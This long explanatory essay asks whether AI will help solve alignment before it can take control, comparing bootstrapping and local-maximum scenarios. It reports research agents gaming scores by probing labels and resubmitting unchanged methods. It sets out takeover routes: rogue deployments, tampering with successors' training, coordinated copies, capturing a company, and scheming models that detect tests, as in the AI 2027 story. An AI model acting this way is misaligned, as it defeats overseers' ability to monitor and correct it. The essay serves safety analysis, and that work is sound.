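# Will AI help solve alignment before it can take control? Bootstrapping and local-maximum scenarios compared

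## The two scenarios and the question that separates them

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system robustly pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check. Today's methods depend on people judging what a system does, and people will be poor judges of systems much smarter than themselves, as OpenAI admitted in 2023. Several leading AI companies therefore plan to have AI do much of the remaining research. The plan only works if AI good enough to help arrives before AI strong enough to take control, and early enough for the help to produce meaningful progress.

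A hypothetical company has just finished training such a helper. The system reads papers, writes code, runs experiments overnight and does roughly the work of a good research engineer. The company can run fifty thousand copies of it. The system could not break out of a well-guarded data centre, and if it did, it could not keep the power stations running.

In one scenario, the company spends ten times as much on training its next system and gets something only slightly better. Its rivals do no better. The best AI in the world barely improves for six years, and a large share of those fifty thousand copies works on alignment. They build tests for hidden goals, and human researchers plant such goals in practice models to see whether the tests find them. Most of the tests fail, but a few work. When somebody finds a way to make much better AI again, researchers already have alignment methods that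 people have spent years trying to break.

In the other story, the next system is excellent, and the company puts most of its copies to work on a successor. The successor arrives in five months and builds its own replacement in six weeks. The safety team also has copies, but it is still writing up the first system when the third goes into service. During training, the third system picked up a goal that nobody wanted. It behaves perfectly in every test because it can tell when it is being tested, and people put it in charge of the company's computer security. Some months later, it can act without their permission.

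In a *local-maximum scenario*, AI progress stops or slows, or people hold it, at a level that is useful for alignment research but too low for taking control. In a *bootstrapping scenario*, an AI uses its abilities to gain more ability and resources until it can take control, while alignment is still unsolved. Both names are descriptive rather than established terms, and writers who discuss these two possibilities mostly don't use them.

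A widely read example of such a fork is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, with two endings that branch from the same point. In April 2027 OpenBrain is using Agent-3, which is misaligned but not hostile, to help align its successor. By September it has Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human, which is secretly working against the company. OpenBrain therefore has about five months to use Agent-3 before the dangerous system arrives. The safety team raises the alarm, but its evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The endings branch on what people then decide in a meeting. In the "race" ending the company carries on. In the "slowdown" ending it learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, though the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*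 calls it plausible that a system like Agent-4 would resist.

In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), Scott Alexander asked whether an AI that could kill everyone would arrive before or after AIs that could work out how to stop it. He expected the helpers first, but still put the chance of everyone dying at around 33%. He argued that there will be many intermediate generations between present AI and the dangerous AI, some of them as smart as the greatest human geniuses. The dangerous AI would have to develop its weapons in secret, because people would switch it off if they found out, while the intermediate systems would get all the computing power, data and human cooperation they could use. In his pessimistic case the helpers also come first, but some or all of them are only pretending to help. He also allowed that if superweapons turn out to be easy to invent, the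 time between the helpers and the dangerous AI will be very short. The helpers therefore need to come first, but that doesn't settle how long the gap lasts or whether their work is any good.

### The basic terms

An AI system is aligned if it behaves as people want it to, even where no one is checking. *Alignment research* is work on making AI systems aligned and on finding out whether they are. Finding out is a large part of the work because aligned and misaligned systems can look the same from the outside, much as good and bad wiring do once the wall is up.

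A system can be misaligned without scheming. Agent-3, for example, tells people what they want to hear. *Scheming* means strategically pursuing a hidden goal while appearing cooperative. Alexander compares it to an American who secretly supports the Soviet Union. If he is clever, he acts patriotic for years, joins the CIA and waits for information worth passing on.

*Takeover* means AI systems disempowering humanity against its will. It might happen suddenly, as in a coup, or gradually, as when an elderly shop owner's manager takes on the accounts, and later the lease, until the owner finds he can no longer sack him.

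The *usefulness threshold* is the capability level at which AI greatly speeds up alignment research. The *takeover threshold* is the level at which AI could take over, given the defences in place. Tighter computer security or closer monitoring raises the takeover threshold without any change to the AI. If the usefulness threshold is lower, there is a window in which AI can greatly speed up alignment research but can't yet take over. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this window the "AI for AI safety sweet spot".

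*Handoff* is the point at which humans leave safety research and its main decisions to AI systems. A couple who give their savings to a fund manager have not handed off while they read every statement, but they have once they stop reading and sign away the right to withdraw. Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that AI could do alignment research as well as the best human experts without a handoff. The research could run at full speed while people evaluate the results as they come out and step in only when they see a problem.

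### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes the contest between the scenarios as one between two loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems do some of the research that makes AI more capable, and the more capable systems then do that research better. In the safety loop, people apply AI that they can already use safely to the alignment problem. They use it to find ways of building the next level of AI safely, to measure how risky that level is, and to strengthen *capability restraint*, the ability to deliberately slow, pause or limit development. If they succeed, they can safely use stronger AI in the next round.

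He distinguishes the capability frontier, which is the most capable AI that a developer has built so far, from the safety range, which ends at the most capable AI that the developer could handle safely. The capabilities loop pushes the frontier up. The safety loop can extend the range or help people keep the frontier where it is. Loss of control becomes likely when the frontier moves past the safety range.

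An AI that can design, run and debug experiments for alignment research can do much of the same work for capabilities research, because the daily work of empirical alignment research is a lot like that of any machine-learning research. An AI that crosses the usefulness threshold is therefore likely to speed up the capabilities loop as well. Carlsmith worries that AIs will gain the skills needed for capabilities research well before those needed for safety. If alignment research then still depends on slow and scarce humans while capabilities research does not, he expects disaster unless people show great restraint or the alignment problem turns out to be easy.

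He mentions a drawback of restraint in a footnote. Holding frontier capabilities fixed also fixes the quality of the AI labour available for safety work, so the safety loop stops compounding. This drawback is inherent in a local-maximum scenario, where alignment researchers get time but their AI tools stop getting much better.

A commenter on the essay objected that its picture has one frontier and one safety range, when every developer has its own and humanity's survival depends on all of them. The commenter also considered a single scale of capability oversimplified, but tolerable in a toy model. Carlsmith replied that he had weighed simplicity against subtlety and did not regret his choice. That seems fair for explaining the loops. But the objection about multiple developers still applies to the story of the six quiet years, because those years would have been worth little if one rival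 had found a way around the wall.

### "Bootstrapping" and "local maximum"

People use "bootstrapping" for two nearly opposite things. In older arguments about AI risk, it means a system improving itself, or building better successors, until humans cannot stop it. In AI companies' plans, it means using each generation of AI to align the next. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the word in this hopeful sense. It argues that the first AIs humans defer to need not be perfectly aligned or wise, because they would work on improving their own alignment and wisdom. The full phrase *alignment bootstrapping* distinguishes the plan from the bootstrapping scenario.

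The two can involve the same process, so using the same word for both is more than a nuisance. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is doing alignment bootstrapping when things go wrong. It relies on Agent-4 to help build an aligned Agent-5, but Agent-4 works to align Agent-5 to Agent-4. On paper, the project looks the same as it would if Agent-4 were doing what OpenBrain intended.

In mathematics, a local maximum is a point higher than everything near it, though there may be a higher point elsewhere. A hiker in fog who only walks uphill will end up at a local maximum. The phrase can mean three different things when applied to AI progress.

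It can mean a technical plateau, where more computing power, data and money stop producing much more capability. A plateau limits every developer at once, without a treaty. But nobody chooses when it starts, and it may well start before AI reaches the usefulness threshold, which would leave plenty of time for alignment research but little help from AI.

A local maximum can mean the limit of one method until researchers find another, which is the sense closest to the hiker analogy. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so it will soon reach the limits of the paradigm behind Agent-4, and Agent-5 is planned to have a substantially different architecture. Researchers still using the old method would find it hard to tell such a limit from a plateau. The limit could end without warning when any company finds a new method, and alignment methods that researchers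 built around the old kind of system may not carry over to the new one.

A local maximum can also mean a deliberate hold, though strictly speaking this isn't a maximum, because people could go further and choose to stop. Kokotajlo's team described a hold of this kind in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China strike a verified deal against runaway AI progress, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment. The idea is to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to a remark reported in Axios' *First look* (2026). Of the three kinds of local maximum, only a hold lets people aim for a level they choose, but it lasts only as long as everyone who matters keeps to it.

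### Where the plan came from

The hopeful sense of bootstrapping dates back to at least March 2021, when writers were already linking to a post titled *Bootstrapped Alignment*. The version that shaped company plans came from Jan Leike of OpenAI, who in 2022 proposed aiming for a "minimal viable product" for alignment. In business, the term means the roughest version of a product that does its job. Leike meant an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable ones, so that humans wouldn't have to solve the whole problem themselves.

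Carlsmith later made the case more precise by defining the helper as AI that safely does every mental task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building this helper is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if humans could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build the helper, and they might be able to build the helper even if the superintelligence is beyond them. This is a good reason to build the helper first, but it doesn't show that humans can build either one, or that they will have enough time to do so.

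OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. It would use AI to help humans judge work too difficult for them to judge alone, automate the search for bad behaviour and suspect internal workings, and train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI gave the project four years and 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. Its standard for success included evidence good enough to convince the machine-learning and safety community that the problem was solved.

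The team lasted less than a year. Quartz reported that Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024 and that OpenAI disbanded the team, saying other research groups would absorb its work. According to Fortune (2024), the company never delivered the promised computing power. That is reason to doubt that a company will keep such a commitment, but it is little evidence about whether the research would have worked.

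The plan remained in use after the team ended. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, which criticises the plan, finds it at the centre of Google DeepMind's approach, under the name "amplified oversight", and of Anthropic's, under "scalable oversight". It also finds the plan in separate proposals by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* sets out a strategy for early systems that may turn out misaligned, which it compares to the rails that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. The strategy is to make it a top priority to build and test safeguards that catch a misaligned model, so that the developers can correct course.

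The critic's summary of all these plans has two steps. Developers build AI that is powerful enough to do AI research but not yet powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence, and then use it to speed up alignment research, they hope by enough to finish the job. The question of order concerns the first step, which assumes that such an AI can exist. Some people deny this. Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, wrote in 2024 that the strategy "has an ordering error", because developers need alignment before they can safely get the help. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, went further in early 2024, arguing that humanity should work on making people smarter before it attempts technical alignment.

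## How capable an AI must be to help with alignment research

Whether an AI can be both useful and harmless depends partly on how capable it must be to do the work. Helping with alignment can mean fixing a broken script or deciding whether the next system is safe to build. Fixing the script requires far less ability and trust.

### From crisp tasks to fuzzy ones

Suppose a research team suspects that a model gives worse answers when it believes nobody will check them. To test this, the team has to write code, and they can see whether it runs. They then have to run the test on a dozen models, which is tedious, but a colleague can repeat the runs and compare the numbers. Tasks like these are crisp, meaning that people can tell quickly and easily whether the work succeeded.

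The design of the test is harder to judge. The model has to believe that nobody is watching, but the test will produce results even if it doesn't. Next, the team needs an idea for a remedy. It can try the idea out, but a good idea may fail for an incidental reason, such as too little training data. If the bad answers do become rare, the model may have stopped giving them, or it may have become better at noticing tests, and the score would be the same in both cases. Somebody also has to decide whether the question is worth six months of work. That is a fuzzy task, because experts disagree about the answer and may still disagree once the results are in.

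Carlsmith sorts research in much the same way. He puts "number-go-up" work at the crisp end, where people only check whether some measurement improved. Normal science is in the middle, where they ask whether an experiment was interesting and whether a hypothesis fits the data. Conceptual research is at the fuzzy end, where no experiment or proof settles the question and people have to think and argue about it. He counts philosophy, futurism and some parts of alignment research as conceptual. He considers humanity's record in conceptual research much weaker than in the sciences, and mistakes in it are also the easiest to miss.

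AI will probably get good at crisp tasks before fuzzy ones, because developers can train a system directly against a reliable score, which fuzzy tasks don't have. Developers could use examples of excellent work instead, but Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with few such examples and few experts to grade new attempts.

### Three levels of usefulness

At the lowest level, AI speeds up human researchers, who still choose the questions and interpret the results. An AI can do this without having interesting ideas of its own. In a hypothetical project where coding and running experiments take 80% of the time, AI that makes that part ten times faster would cut the total to 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, making the project about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the project could be at most five times as fast, because the human work would still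 take 20% of the original time. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. Any real project has some human share, which limits the speed-up until AI can also choose the questions and interpret the results.

The next level is the *alignment MVP*, named after Leike's minimum viable product. Leike asked only for a speed-up, so a very good assistant might be enough for his version. Carlsmith's version has to match the top human experts at everything, including noticing that a whole line of research is going nowhere. "Alignment MVP" here means Carlsmith's version, because an AI that meets only Leike's description belongs at the first level or somewhere between the two.

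Developers who build a capable enough AI may still fail to get the work out of it, which Carlsmith treats as a separate problem. They may lack the examples needed to elicit expert research, or may not have done the tedious engineering. A scheming AI might also withhold good work. Even an alignment MVP may need human supervision, so reaching this level of capability doesn't make a handoff safe.

The highest level is *deferable AI*. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses "deferring" to mean letting AIs do virtually all the work of building more capable and better aligned successors, handle outside dangers such as other developers' AI, and make the strategic decisions. A deferable AI is just capable enough to take over all of this. Greenblatt wants developers to hand over to AIs only slightly above that minimum, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme.

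The minimum is still high because a deferable AI needs good judgement in areas where it gets little or no feedback. It has to anticipate safety problems that nobody has seen yet and decide when to stop improving safety and build something stronger. With an alignment MVP, people can still make those decisions, so an AI could help if it were an excellent experimenter but a poor strategist. After a handoff, the AI makes those decisions itself, so it also needs to be good at strategy.

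Greenblatt proposes, as a reasonable target, an AI that matches top human experts at safety research and at making the wider situation go well, and that keeps this up through the equivalent of decades of human work. It wouldn't have to be superhuman at every subtask, because its strengths could make up for its weaknesses. But he concedes that nobody really knows what would be enough. Human experts disagree strongly about what should happen, and an AI with only their level of judgement might be just as confused. He guesses that this level would still be enough, because the AIs could test many of the disputed points and pursue several strategies in parallel.

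A deferable AI may need to learn from scarce evidence as well as the best humans do, because some of its decisions would concern situations with very little data. But an AI with that ability could also train on far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, and might soon be far better than humans in most fields. Greenblatt tentatively thinks that such learning isn't necessary. If he is wrong, developers could not hand over to a system of roughly human ability, because any system fit for the job would already be much more capable than humans.

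AI may also reach these levels at very different times. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve some skills and may neglect others that safety work depends on. Greenblatt therefore wants developers to work deliberately on the skills needed for safety, including conceptual research and sound judgement, so that AI can take over safety work earlier relative to when it becomes more dangerous.

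### What agents can do with a score

AI agents can now do very well on alignment problems that have a clear score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents a problem that stands in for humans supervising AI smarter than themselves. A stronger model has to learn from training examples labeled by a weak model, without copying the weak model's many mistakes. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, made by Anthropic, where co-author Leike now works.

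The score for this problem is the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result of the method} - \text{result of the weak teacher}}{\text{result with correct labels} - \text{result of the weak teacher}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They proposed their own methods, ran the experiments and shared findings on a forum. They did worse when the researchers imposed a fixed workflow, and some of their successes came in directions the researchers had expected to fail.

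The agents' methods worked less reliably outside the data on which they scored 0.97. The best method also worked on math and coding problems, but a second method failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, and they tried only one way of getting the signal it needs from the model.

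The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they learned the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up. On the coding problems, they ignored the weak teacher and ran the programs to find out which were correct. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. People had chosen the problem and designed the score, and they also had to notice when the score stopped measuring what they intended.

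Wen and colleagues conclude that designing good measurements is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research, in place of having and testing ideas. Clark (2026), discussing the work in *Import AI 454* in April, considered the main question to be when machines will be able to propose their own research directions effectively, because that was the only meaningful part of the project left to humans.

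### Ten known failures and 28 human researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) moved from a stand-in problem to faults that real models have. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten of them, including sycophancy, where a model gives way to a user's mistaken belief; deception, where it states something it knows to be false; and prompt injection, where it obeys instructions hidden in a document.

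For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small, freely available model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, looked at a leaderboard of the methods tried so far and chose a new training method. Before seeing any results, it wrote a short paper describing the method, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, sent it to a separate program for scoring and started again.

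The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method had closed. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n results), so an agent couldn't make up for neglecting one test by doing very well on another. For example, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

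The researchers also checked capability, because a model that refuses every request is safe from jailbreaks but useless. They disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test of mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions lay entirely below the original model's. A method could still pass if it caused a small loss on these tests, or a large loss in an ability they didn't cover, such as coding.

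The winning methods held up fairly well. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison under Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through conversations meant to provoke misbehaviour. But real improvements can still leave most of a problem unsolved. In runs that the researchers used to compare versions of their set-up, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap on sycophancy.

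The comparison with humans is the study's most striking result and the easiest to overread. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, had written a paper on at least one of the failures, and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. The AI cost about $4 an hour, while the humans were paid $150 an hour.

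But the humans had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The best of that many noisy results will tend to look better than it is. The humans might also have done much better if they could have tested an idea, seen it fail and tried another. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. They see the result as evidence that agents can search through promising methods on a scale humans can't match, with humans choosing the tests beforehand and refining the methods afterwards.

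They also tested whether human guidance helped. In 30 runs, the agents started from a human idea and had to try it faithfully before they could drop it. In another 30, the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference either. This seems to contradict the earlier study, in which Wen and colleagues got much better results when they started each agent in a different broad direction.

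The difference may come from how thoroughly people had already explored the problems. Many published methods partly work on the ten failures, and the agents relied on them heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a published technique. In a single test run without the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap, down from 29.4%. Even the "unguided" agents, which had no human idea to start from, read that survey, so they had plenty of human guidance. The finding therefore supports the claim that one more expert idea adds little on a well-studied problem with a good way to score results, but not the broader claim that agents no longer need people to set directions.

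In a smaller experiment, the agents worked on a much stronger model. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying different training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than the agent. The best version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent used only about 2,400 training examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the agent had optimised for the same kind of audit that was used to grade its work. The audit also covered only ten known failures, so the result is weak evidence about alignment as a whole.

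Chen and colleagues describe three ways in which letting AI align AI this way could go wrong. Some failures have no test, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one, so agents have nothing to optimise. Other failures may appear only when an AI works on something for days. Each experiment would then take far longer than 30 minutes, and alignment could improve more slowly than capability. The agents might also cheat. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. No cheat became a winning method, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

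On Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which adds "reliably" to the paper's title and drops "well-characterized". A figure caption there also drops "largely" from the paper's claim that the methods largely preserve capability. The paper's title fits the evidence better than the blog's, since the agents only worked on failures that people had already described and learned to measure. In its own summary, Anthropic more modestly calls the results early positive signals and notes that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

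### The same model without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to answer an open question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The people who graded the agents' work had spent months on the same questions.

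One of these questions is close to alignment research. It was about the personas a language model can take on and how far people can control them, and it came from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data the model was built for. For each question, an agent had six days to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. It got $3,000 to run the AI, additional computing power for experiments and full web access.

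The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only with logistics, such as a bug in the software that connected the model to its tools. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had made a prediction on this point had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the other got a 1. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small or artificial data sets, and when they ran into difficulty, they gave the hypotheses up too soon and settled for something less interesting. In the second project, the agent tried several ways of building a detector, failed, and concluded that there were no usable signals inside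 the model, which the grader called "a huge leap".

The agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. A good researcher might have started again, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, and they finished with more than half of their budget for running the AI unspent. Kirgis and colleagues blame poor judgement of what makes research good enough, a lack of creative responses to problems, a failure to back out of dead ends, a weak sense of time and budget, and a habit of forgetting instructions.

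They repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's own coding software, to see whether their set-up was at fault. The new agent found better data but made many of the same mistakes. It also spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, which left little for testing the one it chose.

Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers who ran the study disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. The standard was also high, since few humans could produce a top conference paper in six days. More time might have helped, but the Opus agents hadn't used all the time they had, and the graders complained mainly about bad choices of experiments and data.

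### Which levels AI has reached

On the evidence from mid-2026, AI is at the first level for crisp tasks. Opus 4.8 could write the code, run the experiments and propose plausible methods, and when people supplied a good way to score results, it could search for improvements faster and more cheaply than they could. But none of the three studies measured how much faster a human alignment team works with such agents. The speedup could be small if the team spends most of its time deciding what to test and what the results mean.

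That may be enough to start on the harder tasks. Carlsmith hopes that AI capable of empirical research will do a huge amount of it on ways to evaluate other AI, including checks for scheming, and that people can then use those methods to judge conceptual work. The AI reviewers in the Kirgis study are a small reason for optimism, because they found real weaknesses that the agents then failed to act on. But both papers were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the reviewers can recognise good research or simply reject everything.

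The systems in these studies had not reached the second level. An alignment MVP has to do every part of the work as well as the best experts, and neither Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.6 Sol could handle an open question in machine learning well enough to satisfy the people who knew it best. A more capable model might do better, but Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research. They plan to run more projects with newer models.

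None of these studies tested whether an AI was fit for handoff, but handoff requires the judgement these agents lacked, and more. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. An AI fit for handoff would have to avoid that kind of mistake for the equivalent of decades, with nobody left to reject flawed work.

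## What an AI would need in order to take control

A company could bring its AI closer to the takeover threshold without training it further or making it any smarter. For example, it could put fifty thousand copies in charge of the company's computer security, or stop reading the copies' logs because they had shown nothing unusual for a year.

### Why the threshold moves

An AI in a well-guarded data centre has to escape or gain access to the controls before anyone notices and switches it off. A widely deployed AI needs less capability to take control, since one that already runs a bank's payments or an army's supplies doesn't have to break into either. It needs even less if people trust it. Access is of little use to an AI if people check every instruction it sends, but they tend to stop checking after years of good service.

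The number of copies matters partly because people can only check so much work. *Ryan Greenblatt on the 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*, an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2025, describes an automated AI company with the equivalent of 20,000 top researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a human. Together they would do a million years of research each year. If 5,000 employees did nothing but check it, each would have to get through 200 years of research every year.

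Many copies of an AI pose a combined threat only if they cooperate. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 2% chance of giving it away, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 700 people, it is below one in a million. Greenblatt suspects that AIs could run vast conspiracies more easily than humans could, because they wouldn't have to recruit people they couldn't trust. Copies of one model also share the same training, so if one keeps quiet, the rest probably will too. That similarity could instead help the defenders, because if the model reliably reported plots, the first copy to hear of one would expose it.

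### A decisive new weapon

An AI could try to gain military superiority by inventing new technology. Greenblatt finds this plausible once AIs are far more capable than humans. They might develop nanotechnology, or something else that people have no defence against. A ban on such work might not help, because AIs running a company's data centre could secretly use its computing power for the research and get laboratory workers to carry out experiments they didn't understand.

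This route requires outstanding physical science, long secrecy and someone to do the manual work. Defenders could interfere with all three. They can monitor what their computers are doing, and physical experiments take time and need equipment that people can find. How capable the AI would need to be depends on how hard such weapons are to invent, which was also the main uncertainty in Alexander's argument.

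Greenblatt describes another version for AIs that are only about as capable as humans, but fast and very well coordinated. They would escape, build up an industrial base and then kill most people with biological weapons. He thinks this is possible in principle, but the AIs might not last long after killing the people who maintain the power stations. They would need robots or human helpers, willing or not, and perhaps enough force to deal with survivors. Greenblatt hadn't worked out how soon there would be enough robots. Until there are, the AIs' dependence on human labour is a built-in defence.

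An AI might get round that defence if it could quickly persuade people to act wildly against their own interests, but Greenblatt isn't sure such persuasion is possible.

### Gradual dependence

People could give an AI some of what it would need to take control. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) describes Magma, an imaginary company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks and rewards it when human judges like the results. Alex becomes a good planner and comes to understand how its own training works. Because the judges make mistakes, Alex earns the most reward by always appearing honest and obedient while misleading them when that gets it a better rating. This does limited damage in the lab, where Alex has little access to the outside world and Magma's engineers can shut it down or go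 back to an older version.

Then Magma sets many copies of Alex to work on science and technology. People still give rewards according to how things seem to be going, but they understand less and less of what the copies are doing. Eventually Alex can do better by taking control of its rewards, and defending that control against people, than by keeping them happy. Cotra argues that this holds even if Alex cares about something other than reward, because control would give it the freedom and resources to pursue that too. People gradually lose the ability to prevent a takeover, though the takeover itself may be a sudden coup.

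Cotra considered takeover more likely than not under three assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful AI they can, this style of training keeps working as AIs become more powerful, and companies guard against everyday misbehaviour but hardly at all against takeover. She chose the first and third as a starting point for discussion, not because she believed them. Takeover might not happen if any of the three were false. A deliberate pause would end the race, training could stop producing more powerful AIs, or a company that took the threat of takeover seriously might catch Alex, the AI in her scenario, before it had much power. Cotra wasn't optimistic about restraint, because she expected somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race ahead if the technology allowed it.

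Her argument also depends on Alex having goals that extend well beyond its current task. A model that cared only about finishing that task would have little reason to prepare a coup years ahead, however capable it was.

Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Cotra's, describes a version with years of warning signs in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on his blog Cold Takes. In his scenario, AIs fake data to make their algorithms look better, steal money when a company asks them to earn it, and manipulate the emotions of the people training them. Companies train the AIs to stop, and reports of trouble become less frequent. But punishing an AI for theft may teach it only to avoid thefts that somebody will eventually discover. When one character cites a chart of falling incidents as evidence of safety, another replies that the AIs may have become more patient and better at not getting caught.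 By then they may be waiting for a chance to work together to disempower people permanently.

Long before that, the AIs in Karnofsky's story are extremely helpful with safety research. But people don't use them for it much, because making AI more powerful gets far more attention and money.

Taking over by this route requires less scientific ability than inventing a superweapon. The AIs have to be useful enough that people rely on them, and they have to avoid acting too soon. They may also have to cooperate with AIs from rival companies. People could prevent it by staying able to do without AI, for example by keeping engineers who can run the power grid, and by refusing to delegate work they can't check. Both cost money, and a firm that pays for them may lose business to one that doesn't. To illustrate the temptation to delegate such work, Greenblatt describes a company that wants AI to find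 a cure for cancer and might let it direct laboratory staff through experiments that nobody there really understands, with only a few checks.

### Capturing the training of successors

An AI company already has chips, electricity and a large staff working on more capable AI. An AI that secretly controlled such a company wouldn't need weapons or robots of its own, at least at first. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 attempts something like this by trying to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

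Greenblatt describes how an AI takeover could begin. Once AIs write most of a company's code, they might set up a "rogue deployment", in which they use the company's computers without being monitored. They could then tamper with training so that future models served these AIs instead of the company. With so much happening so quickly, people might not know which programs had run.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (August 2026), Cotra describes how this could lead to a takeover. The hidden AIs would recruit each more capable model as it arrived and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company delegated more of its work, the group could gain control of the company and the development of future AI. Governments and armies might depend on AI systems by then, and the group could use that dependence to seize military power. Cotra's prediction that AIs will be capable of setting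 up a rogue deployment within about six months covers only the first step of this scenario.

The AIs would need to be good at computer security, software and machine learning, skills that companies are trying hard to improve in AI anyway. They would also have to deceive people who might be looking for them. An AI that wants a loyal successor has its own alignment problem. If humans don't know how to give a much more capable model the right goals, an AI of roughly human ability may not know either, and could build a successor that has no use for it.

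An AI might be reluctant to build a successor, but waiting is risky for it too. Greenblatt points out that AIs might attempt a takeover early because they fear that models with different preferences will replace them, or because safety research is advancing quickly. A premature attempt that failed would at least warn people.

Developers can make capture harder by keeping separate records of what their computers run, limiting who can change a training run, and having different models check one another's work. Greenblatt considers it very plausible that people could keep control of the first AIs that automate research if they slowed the process somewhat. He thinks they might keep control even at full speed, or with AIs somewhat above human ability, but doubts they could control vastly superhuman AIs that were all misaligned. If he is right, defences can raise the takeover threshold substantially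 but not indefinitely.

### Tests of breaking in and spreading

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured how well models can attack computer networks in a simulation called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of an entire corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. A newer version of Mythos also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

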